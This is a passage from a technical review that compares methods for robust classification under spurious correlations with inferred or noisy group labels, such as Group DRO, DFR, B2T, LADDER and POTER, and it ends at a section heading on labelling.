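Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% with predicted group labels, practically the same as with true labels, even though many of the predicted labels in the small groups were wrong. Using 10% of the validation labels, the predictor was right on 92.1% of landbirds on land and 96.2% of landbirds on water. At those rates, it would put about 276 landbirds on land from the training set into the group "landbirds on water", alongside 177 real ones, for a precision of only 39%. Precision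 for waterbirds on land is about 42%.

Han and Zou's method GIC (2024) also aims for more precise group labels. According to Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, GIC trains a classifier for the spurious feature using comparison data with a different mix of groups, then passes the resulting labels to a method such as Group DRO. In their comparison, Spread Spurious Attribute scores higher than GIC on Waterbirds (89.0% vs. 86.3%) and CelebA (89.8% vs. 89.4%), but lower on CivilComments (69.9% vs. 72.5%).

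### CLIP labels and soft labels

A language description can replace the human labels entirely. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, gave CLIP one text for each value of the spurious feature, such as "male" and "female", and compared each training image with both. They then trained the network with ordinary Group DRO, using the better-matching value for each image, and with their own method, PG-DRO, which keeps CLIP's uncertainty.

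With $s_a(x)$ as the cosine similarity between an image and the text for value $a$, the probability of $a$ is

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_a(x)/T}}{\sum_{b}e^{s_b(x)/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how decisive the probabilities are. Each example then belongs partly to several groups. Its membership $q_{ig}$ is $P(a\mid x_i)$ if group $g$ combines the example's own class with value $a$, and zero otherwise. PG-DRO minimizes

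$$\max_g\left(\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right),\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}$$

This is Group DRO with the group adjustment, except that group sizes can be fractional. If every $q_{ig}$ is 0 or 1, the two objectives are identical. A waterbird on a wooded shore might count as 0.6 of an image on land and 0.4 of one on water, so a mistake about its group does less damage than a wrong hard label would.

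Soft labels help only if unambiguous images get probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose CLIP gave each of the 1,057 training waterbirds on water a 5% chance of being on land. Together they would add the weight of about 53 images to the waterbirds-on-land group, which has only 56 real members. This is as much as if 5% of their hard labels were wrong. A high temperature shifts weight to the wrong group in this way for every image. In the extreme case, both groups in a class have the same average loss and the spurious-feature labels no longer matter.

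| Source of training labels | Waterbirds: hard / soft labels | CelebA: hard / soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no human labels | 87.6% / 89.4% | 87.8% / 88.8% |
| Classifier trained on the validation labels | 88.0% / 91.0% | 88.6% / 90.0% |
| Classifier trained on 5% of the validation labels | 87.5% / 89.2% | 87.5% / 89.4% |
| True labels | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Group DRO scored 3.1 points lower on Waterbirds and 0.9 points lower on CelebA with hard CLIP labels than with true labels. Soft labels recovered about half of the loss on Waterbirds and all of it on CelebA, although the CelebA differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

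Some of the gain may come from tuning. Ghosal and Li searched for the best adjustment $C$ when training with soft labels, which added 5.1 points on Waterbirds. They don't mention the hard-label runs when describing this search. They also chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even the CLIP results depend on some true group labels.

### Errors that depend on the image

Random flips are a convenient model of label noise, but CLIP's errors are systematic, and their causes can make them more or less harmful.

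Label error rates differ between groups. Ghosal and Li report that CLIP found the right background for 97.3% of landbirds on land and 98.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 88.6% of landbirds on water and 83.9% of waterbirds on land. This fits the suspicion that CLIP partly infers the background from the bird. Ghosal and Li suggest another cause, which is that backgrounds in the rarest group are often ambiguous and simple prompts don't capture this ambiguity.

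At these rates, CLIP would correctly place about 47 training images in the waterbirds-on-land group and wrongly add about 18 waterbirds on water, for a precision of 72% and a recall of 84%. Random flips with the same overall error rate, about 3%, would find more of the minority images (97% recall) but also add more wrong ones (63% precision).

Wrongly marking majority examples as minority hurts a balanced last layer much more than missing minority examples does. In the two-feature example with unlimited data, worst-group accuracy stays at 84% if the labeller misses half of each minority group at random but never marks a majority example as minority. It falls to 69% if the labeller finds every minority example but also marks 5% of the majority as minority. With limited data, missed examples also matter, because the smallest marked group sets the size of DFR's balanced sample.

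The effect also depends on which examples the labeller gets wrong. Suppose it labels each example by the sign of $x_s$, the same noisy spurious feature the classifier uses. In the two-feature example, it then mislabels 2.3% of the data, all borderline or misleading cases. A majority example wrongly labelled as minority has a spurious feature that points to the wrong class, so it can train the classifier almost as well as a real minority example. Balancing on these labels gives a worst-group accuracy of 81%, compared with 77% for random flips at the same rate, although precision and recall are identical.

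Image-dependent errors can also do more harm. If CLIP labels a waterbird on land as being on water because the bird looks so much like a duck, the clearest ducks drop out of the "waterbirds on land" group. The remaining birds are the hardest to recognize, so weighting them heavily does less to teach the classifier to rely on the bird. In the extreme case, the inferred label depends only on the bird, so every waterbird is labelled "water", every landbird is labelled "land", and both minority groups are empty.

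Looking at a few dozen images that the labeller wrongly marked as minority can help tell these cases apart, which the overall error rate alone can't do. Mixed or unclear backgrounds suggest a fairly harmless error, while clear ones suggest that the labels depend on something other than the background.

### Wrong class labels

Wrong class labels do more damage than wrong group labels, especially to methods that focus training on high losses. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) show how Group DRO fails when class labels are wrong. They trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the class labels in the first group. Group DRO ended up training only on that group.

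No classifier can predict random flips, so when 20% of a group's labels are flipped, its average logistic loss can't stay below about 0.50, even if the classifier is otherwise perfect. Group DRO therefore keeps reducing the weight of a clean group with a lower loss. The highest test loss of any group was 0.35 with Group DRO and 0.25 with the alternative that Piratla and colleagues propose, which trains on the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups.

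A wrong class label can also put an example in the wrong group. If 10% of the Waterbirds class labels are wrong and the groups use those labels, about 350 landbirds on land join about 50 real examples in the "waterbirds on land" group. The group's precision is then only 13%, and Group DRO gives the most weight to a group of mostly mislabeled images.

Jo and colleagues tested this on both image benchmarks by flipping class labels throughout the training set. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

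| | Trained with group information | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | full network | 90.6% / 89.3% | 72.9% / 66.9% | 54.3% / 59.5% | 52.2% / 54.8% |
| AFR | last layer | 88.3% / 80.9% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.2% / 67.7% | 52.9% / 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | last layer | 91.0% / 83.9% | 82.4% / 80.0% | 74.7% / 78.1% | 68.9% / 70.2% |
| POTER | full network | 90.9% / 90.4% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 87.9% / 82.8% | 85.3% / 78.2% |

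AFR and KNN-RAD retrain the last layer using their own signals instead of group labels. Group DRO loses about 18 points on Waterbirds when 10% of the class labels are wrong. Group DRO loses almost nothing with the background labels predicted by Spread Spurious Attribute, about 7% of which are wrong.

Training only the last layer does not by itself protect against wrong labels, as AFR's results on the image benchmarks show. On CivilComments, however, AFR fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% when 30% of class labels were flipped, while Group DRO fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. Jo and colleagues explain that AFR's validation data lead it to choose almost uniform weights on this dataset, and the class balancing it still does is most of what is needed there.

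*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) introduces KNN-RAD. Plain RAD marks misclassified examples as minority, so when a majority example has the wrong class label, a correct prediction counts as an error and RAD marks the example as minority. KNN-RAD first replaces each class label with the majority vote of the example's nearest neighbours in feature space, which works because a trained network usually groups the classes into separate clusters. Stromberg and colleagues advise against using this method to repair group labels, since ordinary training gives a network no reason to separate groups as cleanly as it separates classes.

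The nearest-neighbour vote fails when the errors cluster. Jo and colleagues flipped class labels only in the minority groups of Waterbirds. KNN-RAD scored 88.1% with 10% of those labels wrong, but 7.5% with 60% wrong, because at that rate most neighbours from the same group have the wrong label too.

### Optimal-transport reweighting

POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues introduced, doesn't use losses to choose its weights. It compares the training images with a *reference set*, which in the standard setting consists of the validation images from the minority groups. *Optimal transport* is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability mass, where the cost here is the squared distance between two images in a pretrained network's feature space. The method has four steps:

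1. For each class, find the cheapest way to move the mass of the training images onto the reference images of the same class.
2. Give each training image $i$ a score $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more mass.
3. Set its weight in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, then rescale the weights so that the classes count equally.
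4. Train the whole network once with ordinary ERM, drawing images according to these weights.

When a landbird in a forest is mislabeled "waterbird", its image is compared with images of real waterbirds in forests. If the pretrained features separate the two kinds of bird, the mislabeled image is far from these reference images and gets a low weight. An ordinary waterbird on open water also gets a low weight, because its background differs from the reference images. A waterbird on water with some land in view gets a higher weight, much as it would with soft group labels.

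On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, where 1 is the weight in ordinary training. These weights raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 12% of the total weight. Replacing optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images reduced worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%. With plain distances, many similar training images can all score well because they are near the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport divides a limited amount of mass among them.

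POTER depends on group labels through its reference set. When 30% of the class labels in that set were flipped, about 60% of its "waterbirds" were landbirds, but worst-group accuracy was still 82.5%. Jo and colleagues also tried using the entire Waterbirds validation set as the reference, without group labels, and reached 89.3%. But that set is already balanced across backgrounds. The equivalent CelebA set would have few blond men, and they don't report this test on CelebA.

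In their main noise experiments, Jo and colleagues also matched the reference to the kind of noise. They used a reference balanced between majority and minority groups when class labels were flipped at random, and minority images alone when errors were concentrated in the minority. This improved their results but may not be possible in practice, because someone with an unfamiliar dataset would have to guess which kind of noise it has.

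### The two repairs compared

None of these studies gives the same wrong group labels to both last-layer retraining and full-network training. The closest comparison is on CelebA, where the precision of the "blond men" group, calculated from the published error rates, is similar in two pairs of experiments:

| Repair | Source of wrong gender labels | Precision for "blond men" | Worst-group accuracy: correct labels → wrong labels |
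|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, subsampling | 5% random flips | 55% | 86.1% → 84.1% |
| Full network, Group DRO | predictor trained on 10% of validation labels | 51% | 88.5% → 90.0% |
| Last layer, subsampling | 10% random flips | 36% | 86.1% → 83.0% |
| Full network, Group DRO | predictor trained on 5% of validation labels | 39% | 88.5% → 86.7% |

The full network loses less in both pairs, as one would expect if Group DRO makes up for some of the errors. But the evidence is weak. The differences are a few points at most, and results vary by one or two points between runs. The last-layer experiments flip group labels at random, while the predictor's errors depend on the image and may be less harmful. The objectives also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training more layers matters. Running Group DRO on the last layer with the same predicted labels would separate the effect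 of the objective from that of training more layers.

On Waterbirds the order is reversed. Last-layer retraining lost nothing when 20% of the background labels were flipped, while full-network Group DRO lost 3.1 points with hard CLIP labels, about 3% of which were wrong. The difference comes more from the data than from which layers were trained, because last-layer retraining used the balanced validation set and Group DRO used the skewed training set.

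Even within one method, the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they hurt accuracy. Group DRO scored 87.6% on Waterbirds with CLIP's labels and 88.9% with labels from Spread Spurious Attribute, which had more than twice as many errors. Spread Spurious Attribute had lower precision for waterbirds on land (42% against 72%) but missed only 3 of the 56 images, while CLIP missed 9. Missed images may hurt Group DRO more than false positives, because it can raise the weight of a diluted group but can't do much for images mislabeled as majority. However, the gap in accuracy is small, and the two studies tuned their networks differently.

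In all the experiments on wrong group labels, the researchers used correct labels to choose settings and stopping points. Someone with only inferred labels would have to make those choices using a validation set with the same kinds of errors, which could favour a network that still relies on the spurious feature.

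## Which method reaches higher worst-group accuracy with inferred groups?

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that the two methods are about equally accurate when the group labels are correct. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| True group labels | DFR, last layer | Group DRO, full network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
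| MultiNLI | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR leads by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, and Group DRO leads by 3.0 on MultiNLI. The other two gaps are below one point. Neither of the larger gaps is strong evidence about which weights to train. On Waterbirds, DFR has the advantage of retraining on the balanced validation set. On MultiNLI, the objective probably matters more than the choice of weights, since Nguyen and colleagues reached 78.0% by applying Group DRO to the last layer alone.

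Newer methods have not raised worst-group accuracy much above this level for ResNet-50. SCER, from 2025, reached 91.7% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on CelebA with true group labels and full training, so a method that scores around 90% on both with inferred group labels is close to the results with true labels. The main studies of language-inferred groups, B2T and LADDER, test only images, so they offer no comparison on MultiNLI or CivilComments.

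### Full network: B2T with Group DRO

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Group DRO on the groups that CLIP assigned from their keywords. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. In their table, Group DRO with true labels scored slightly lower, at 89.9% and 90.0%, and they suggest that noise in the true labels may explain the difference.

That explanation is possible, since a Waterbirds background filed under "forest" could contain a stream, and CLIP might label it more sensibly than the benchmark does. But the differences are only 0.8 and 0.4 points, and the true-label runs have standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5. Kim and colleagues also copied the competing methods' figures from an earlier paper, so different people tuned the two versions. Well-tuned runs of Group DRO with true labels have scored between about 86% and 91% on both datasets, and B2T falls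 inside that range. The result is good evidence that using inferred labels reduces accuracy little here, but it doesn't do much to show that they work better than true labels.

A second experiment supports this reading. MetaShift is a set of ordinary photographs in which cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors. B2T associated the words "street" and "parked" with misclassified cats, and "room" and "sleeping" with misclassified dogs. Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the minority groups in the training data, in two-class and ten-class versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

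| Classes, minority weight | ERM | Group DRO, B2T labels | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 classes, 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| 2 classes, 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| 10 classes, 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| 10 classes, 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 classes, 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

True group labels give higher worst-group accuracy than inferred labels in five of the six settings, by an average of 1.5 points in those five. With two classes, inferred labels still achieve between 88% and 97% of the improvement over ERM that true labels achieve. With ten classes, neither improves much on ERM.

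Irrelevant keywords may do little harm. On CelebA, Kim and colleagues added groups based on the word "face", which fits nearly every image. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, well within the variation between runs. They argue that an irrelevant keyword splits the data roughly at random, which leaves the Group DRO solution unchanged. This should hold as long as the groups stay large. Splitting the 56 waterbirds on land into several groups would be riskier, because Group DRO could focus on the loss from a handful of images.

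They also searched for keywords in the errors of a classifier after Group DRO training. "Man" was no longer on the list for blond hair, nor "bamboo" on the list for waterbirds, but the similarity score for "forest" had only dropped from 2.27 to 1.97. So a classifier with good worst-group accuracy can still make a disproportionate share of its remaining errors on birds in forests.

### Last layer: LADDER

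Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and three medical datasets. DFR and Group DRO used true group labels. The second row gives results for a last layer retrained with balanced classes and no group labels.

| Worst-group score | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH (chest X-rays) | RSNA (mammograms) | VinDr (mammograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
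| Last layer, balanced classes | 79.7% | 87.3% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER has the highest worst-group accuracy in every column. It beats DFR by 3.2 percentage points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on RSNA and 14.4 on VinDr. The corresponding figures in the text, 3.6%, 7.3% and 21.1%, are relative improvements.

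LADDER's lead over DFR on Waterbirds depends on an unusually weak run of DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9% for DFR, and most other researchers who have repeated the experiment got 91% to 93%, so LADDER's 91.4% is no improvement. It is also not evidence that the language labels helped, since LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% on the same validation images by balancing only the classes.

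On CelebA, class balancing alone reaches 87.3% in LADDER's comparison, slightly more than DFR with true group labels, so the hypotheses account for at most 1.6 points. The gap is this small even though blond men remain rare after class balancing, which should make CelebA the better test. LaBonte and colleagues got only 73.7% from class-balanced retraining, so the benefit of group labels on CelebA seems to depend heavily on how the class-balanced baseline is trained and tuned.

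Ghosh and colleagues also tried a vision transformer (ViT) in place of ResNet-50:

| Worst-group accuracy, ViT | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 53.1% | 80.1% |
| DFR, true labels | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| LADDER | 84.5% | 83.4% |

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining with DFR gains 25 points over ERM, while full training with Group DRO gains only two. Group DRO gains little over ERM when a network fits all its training data, and strong weight decay or early stopping usually fixes this. The transformer's low score under Group DRO may therefore reflect missing regularization more than any limit of full training.

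### The medical results

LADDER's largest gains are on medical images, where its hypotheses can draw on text that ordinary captioning models can't produce. For chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a chest tube, Ghosh and colleagues used real radiology reports. For mammograms, where the shortcut is calcifications (small calcium deposits), they used template sentences written with a radiologist's help.

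The score in these columns is narrower than the usual worst-group accuracy. It covers only patients who have the disease but not the shortcut, a group fixed in advance, so a classifier that called every patient ill would score 100%. Retraining on balanced data tends to make a classifier call more patients ill, because disease is rare in the original data. In RSNA, for example, only 486 of 11,913 patients have cancer.

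The accompanying average is the area under the ROC curve, which such a shift wouldn't affect because it doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold for calling a patient ill. On VinDr, that area was 86.9% for ERM and 86.2% for LADDER, while accuracy on the chosen group rose from 45.6% to 82.5%. Some of the rise could come from a lower threshold alone. Accuracy on healthy patients, with and without calcifications, would show how much.

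The medical results also call for caution. Almost all of them have a standard deviation of 0.0, which is hard to believe for three independent training runs, so they may be single runs. Calcifications are also a real sign of breast cancer, so they are not a spurious feature in the sense that a bamboo forest is. A classifier that relies on them too much will miss cancers without them, but one that ignored them entirely would perform worse.

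### Several shortcuts at once

LADDER has a separate last layer for each hypothesis, which should help most when a classifier relies on several cues. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. They compared LADDER with Whac-A-Mole, an earlier method that requires the kinds of shortcut to be specified in advance. A gap is the change in accuracy when a cue points to the wrong type of car.

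| | ERM | Whac-A-Mole | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.4% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Background gap | −15.3 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| Object gap | −11.2 | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| Gap when both mislead | −69.2 | −5.8 | −3.8 |

LADDER has the smallest gaps and needs less prior knowledge. According to the table's caption, it also has higher accuracy, but that doesn't follow from the smaller gaps. Gaps on this benchmark are usually measured from average accuracy. On that basis, accuracy when both cues mislead is 95.2 − 5.8 = 89.4% for Whac-A-Mole and 92.2 − 3.8 = 88.4% for LADDER. Whac-A-Mole is also more accurate when only one cue misleads. LADDER's accuracy is more even across groups partly because it is lower on the easy ones.

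Even so, a drop from 69 points to 4 is a strong result for a method that retrains only linear layers. The frozen features must have contained most of the information needed for the task, despite two shortcuts in the training data.

### How much depends on the captions?

LADDER's main results use BLIP captions, while B2T uses ClipCap. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the image experiments with four captioning models, which allows one comparison of LADDER and B2T with the same captioner.

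| Method and captioner | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER, ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| LADDER, BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| LADDER, BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| LADDER, GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| B2T with Group DRO, ClipCap | 90.7% | 90.4% |

When both methods use ClipCap, LADDER leads by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and B2T leads by 3.0 points on CelebA. With GPT-4o's captions, LADDER leads on Waterbirds and nearly ties with B2T on CelebA. The choice of captioner can therefore change worst-group accuracy as much as the choice of method.

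The captions have only an indirect influence, through which hypotheses the language model generates. A better captioner may lead to a cleaner hypothesis, such as "woman" instead of "woman wearing a red dress".

The GPT-4o figures are uncertain because the appendix gives different ones for the same experiment, 94.5% for Waterbirds and 91.9% for CelebA. The appendix also ranks ClipCap last on both datasets, while the table ranks it second on Waterbirds. The choice of language model for writing the hypotheses seems to matter less. Ghosh and colleagues describe the results of four such models as nearly identical on the two image benchmarks, with GPT-4o and Gemini somewhat ahead on medical images.

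One test compared the quality of the groups directly by keeping LADDER's repair the same and replacing its groups with those from Domino and FACTS, two methods that find failures by clustering image embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was lower with either than with LADDER's own groups. Few other tests in this literature change the groups without also changing the training.

### ViG-Bias

Marani and colleagues used their heatmaps to focus B2T's captions, then trained the full network with Group DRO. On CelebA they compared three sources of groups:

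- true labels: 88.4%
- ordinary B2T: 87.8%
- B2T with the heatmaps (ViG-Bias): 91.0%

Taken alone, this result is a gain of 3.2 points over B2T and another case of inferred labels beating true ones. But Kim and colleagues had reached 90.4% with ordinary B2T, so the two B2T runs differ by 2.6 points, nearly as much as the improvement.

It's also unclear why the labels should be much better, since ordinary B2T already finds the right attribute for blond hair, "man". The heatmaps did help with discovery. Among the ten images that seemed to fit each predicted failure group best, the share that actually belonged to it rose from 64% to 70% on CelebA and from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds. That improvement may not carry over to labels for 162,770 training images, and precision and recall for those labels would show whether it does.

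### Self-guided mitigation from captions

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, also start from captions but never name a single spurious feature. Their method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC), collects every noun and adjective that appears at least ten times in the captions of the training images. For each word $a$ and class $c$, let $p$ be the classifier's accuracy on images of that class whose captions contain the word, and $q$ its accuracy on the rest of the class. The *spuriousness score* is

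$$\gamma(a,c)=\tanh\left|\log\frac{p}{q}\right|=\frac{|p^2-q^2|}{p^2+q^2}$$

If the classifier is right on 95% of waterbirds with "ocean" in the caption and 60% of the others, the score is 0.43. Because the score uses an absolute value, a word also scores high when the classifier does badly on images with that word in the caption. The ten highest-scoring words for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch", and those for landbirds included "boat", "beach" and "water".

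The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each image by a list of scores, one for each word, with a zero for every word missing from its caption.
2. Sort these lists into three clusters, which bring together images on which the classifier relies on similar cues.
3. Replace the last layer with one that predicts the class and the cluster together, so two classes give six outputs. Train this layer and the rest of the network on batches that draw equally from the clusters of each class.
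4. Recompute the scores with the new network and repeat. At test time, keep the predicted class and ignore the cluster.

LBC is therefore a full-network method. One weakness is that it computes $p$ and $q$ on the training images. If the network has memorized those images, both values are 1 and every score is zero. The published scores are well above zero, so the network evidently hadn't memorized the images, but longer training could make the method fail without warning.

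Zheng and colleagues ran LBC twice, once with no group labels and once with true validation labels to choose the final network. Without group labels, they chose the network by its average accuracy over the validation images that contain each word.

| LBC | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| True validation labels for model selection | 88.1% | 87.4% |

On CelebA, choosing the network without true labels lowers worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points, more than the gap between any two of the language-based methods in the captioner comparison. B2T chooses the network by its validation worst-group accuracy, so someone without human labels may not reach B2T's 90.4%.

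The same study lists DFR at 80.2% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% in the original DFR paper. The two papers apparently used different versions of the method. Zheng and colleagues appear to have let DFR use validation group labels to choose settings but not to fit the last layer, and most of DFR's benefit comes from fitting the last layer with those labels.

### CLIP as the classifier

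When CLIP itself is the classifier, a description can help without retraining. CLIP normally compares an image with a prompt such as "a photo of a landbird". Kim and colleagues added keywords to make prompts such as "a photo of a landbird in the forest", then averaged the text embeddings of each class's prompts. The averaged embedding represents the bird in many settings, so any one background affects the match less.

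| Worst-group accuracy, CLIP without training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| With the benchmark's group names | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| With B2T keywords typical of failures | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| With B2T keywords typical of successes | 45.4% | 72.9% |

Specific keywords give higher accuracy than the general names "land" and "water", and the wrong keywords reduce it. In a similar test, Marani and colleagues raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.0% to 55.0% with B2T keywords and to 63.1% with ViG-Bias keywords. Even with these gains, CLIP remains almost 30 points below a retrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

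Light fine-tuning lies between last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning. Project-Probe-Aggregate, by Zhu and colleagues, trains a small part of a CLIP-based classifier. It infers groups from a classifier's errors rather than from a description, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well language labels work.

### Why the scores can't identify the better repair

In the published results, LADDER's worst-group accuracy is 0.7 points higher than B2T's on Waterbirds and 1.5 points lower on CelebA. Both gaps amount to only a few images. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so if that is the worst group, the gap is four or five birds. The CelebA test set has about 180 blond men, and 1.5 points is fewer than three of them.

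Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because the methods differ in almost everything:

| | B2T with Group DRO | LADDER |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | whole network | final layer |
| Data used for the repair | skewed training set | held-out validation data |
| Source of group labels | CLIP's own image embedding | classifier's features, mapped to CLIP's |
| Objective | highest group loss | balanced data for each attribute |
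| Final layers | one | one per hypothesis, chosen for each image |
| Choice of settings | validation worst-group accuracy | no annotated groups, according to the paper |

The balanced validation set in Waterbirds gives LADDER an advantage. B2T benefits from tuning, because Kim and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds for 300 epochs each and kept the epoch with the best validation worst-group accuracy, so they chose among up to 2,400 versions of the network. LADDER's separate final layers also make it more flexible than a single linear layer, so its score doesn't measure last-layer retraining alone.

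### An experiment that would isolate the choice

A fair test would hold all of this fixed and change only which weights are trained. Nguyen and colleagues came close with true labels, in the experiment that trained either the head or the full network on the same second part of the training data. It needs inferred labels as a further condition:

1. Split the ordinary training set in two. Train one network on the first part with ERM.
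2. Label the second part once, with one description and one labelling model, and save the labels.
3. Starting from the same ERM network, retrain on the second part four ways: head or full network, each with Group DRO and with balanced subsamples.
4. Repeat with true labels, and again with the inferred labels shuffled among the images of each class.
5. Give every version the same number of tuning runs. Choose settings once by inferred validation groups and once by true ones, and measure final accuracy with true groups.

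The shuffled labels keep the class balance and group sizes but contain no information about the background, so the difference in worst-group accuracy between inferred and shuffled labels shows how much the description contributes.

Let $A$ be worst-group accuracy. The quantity of interest is how much more the full network loses than the head when inferred labels replace true ones:

$$D=\left(A_{\text{full}}^{\text{true}}-A_{\text{full}}^{\text{inferred}}\right)-\left(A_{\text{head}}^{\text{true}}-A_{\text{head}}^{\text{inferred}}\right)$$

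A positive $D$ means that wrong labels hurt full fine-tuning more than last-layer retraining. $D$ excludes any advantage that one method already has with true labels. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, last-layer retraining had an advantage of 10 to 12 points with true labels on the image datasets.

To be useful in practice, the test should also include a run in which full training uses both parts of the data, since nobody who planned to retrain the whole network would set aside 70% of the labelled groups. That run would let us compare the best available version of each repair, while $D$ isolates the effect of the weights.

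The test sets would limit the precision of the comparison. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of the worst group's images, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is about 1.2 points with 642 images and 2.4 points with 180. More training runs don't reduce this error, because every run uses the same test images. For Waterbirds, researchers could paste the test birds onto many more backgrounds, which would reduce the part of the error that comes from the scenery. For CelebA, they would need new photographs of blond men.

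## What does each method cost?

Training a network takes forward passes, which turn inputs into predictions, and backward passes, which compute how to change the weights. A backward pass needs about as much computation as two forward passes, so training on one image takes about as much as three forward passes. We can use this rule to compare the methods by counting images.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained their CelebA network for 50 epochs. A full-network repair of the same length would cost

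$$162{,}770\times 50\times 3\approx 24.4\text{ million forward passes}$$

Last-layer retraining needs one forward pass for each of the 19,867 validation images, about 1,200 times fewer passes than full fine-tuning. Fitting the layer adds almost no computation. Passing one image through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications, while one gradient step on DFR's 728 saved feature lists takes about 3 million. DFR tries seven penalty strengths and then averages ten fits. At a thousand steps each, those 17 fits would take about as much computation as passing a dozen images through the network.

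The factor of 1,200 leaves out training the original ERM network, which both repairs need because B2T and LADDER start from that network's mistakes. If it hasn't been trained yet, last-layer retraining takes about 24.4 million passes in total and the full-network repair takes about 48.8 million, a factor of two. The gap also shrinks when the full-network repair is short. One epoch on CelebA takes only 25 times as much compute as saving the validation features.

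LADDER takes more compute than plain DFR because it has to learn the map from the classifier's features to CLIP's. Ghosh and colleagues fit this map on the training images, so each image goes through both networks. On CelebA that brings the total to about 345,000 passes, which is only 1.4% of the compute for a 50-epoch run if both networks use the same amount per image.

Measured times are consistent with the counts. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR, which retrains the last layer without training group labels, took 6% longer than ERM on average over five datasets, including the time to save the features. JTT, which trains a second full network, took 205% longer. Its first stage converges slowly, and its second trains on many copies of the misclassified examples. They didn't time Group DRO, but it processes as many images per epoch as ERM, so one run should take about as long as an ERM run.

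### Searching over settings and descriptions

The gap grows with every setting tried, because last-layer retraining can reuse the same saved features when the penalty or group labels change. Qiu and colleagues point out that searching many settings for the last layer takes hardly longer than trying one. For a full network, the compute grows with the number of settings. The table gives the number of forward passes for CelebA, again with 50 epochs per run.

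| | Last layer | Full network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 20,000 | 24 million | 1,200 |
| Seven settings | 20,000 | 171 million | 8,600 |
| Seven settings for each of five descriptions | 20,000 | 855 million | 43,000 |

The last row is a pessimistic case for the full network, because one could tune it for the first description and reuse the settings, or combine several keywords into one set of groups, as B2T does. But even a modest search on Waterbirds, with eight combinations of settings and 300 epochs each, would take 34.5 million forward passes for training alone, nearly 29,000 times the 1,199 that DFR needs.

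The ERM network also needs little tuning if its last layer will be replaced. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight versions on Waterbirds with different learning rates, weight decay, batch sizes and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with the original last layer and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. That five-point spread is still larger than most differences between published methods, so trying two or three ERM networks may be worth the compute.

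### Labelling

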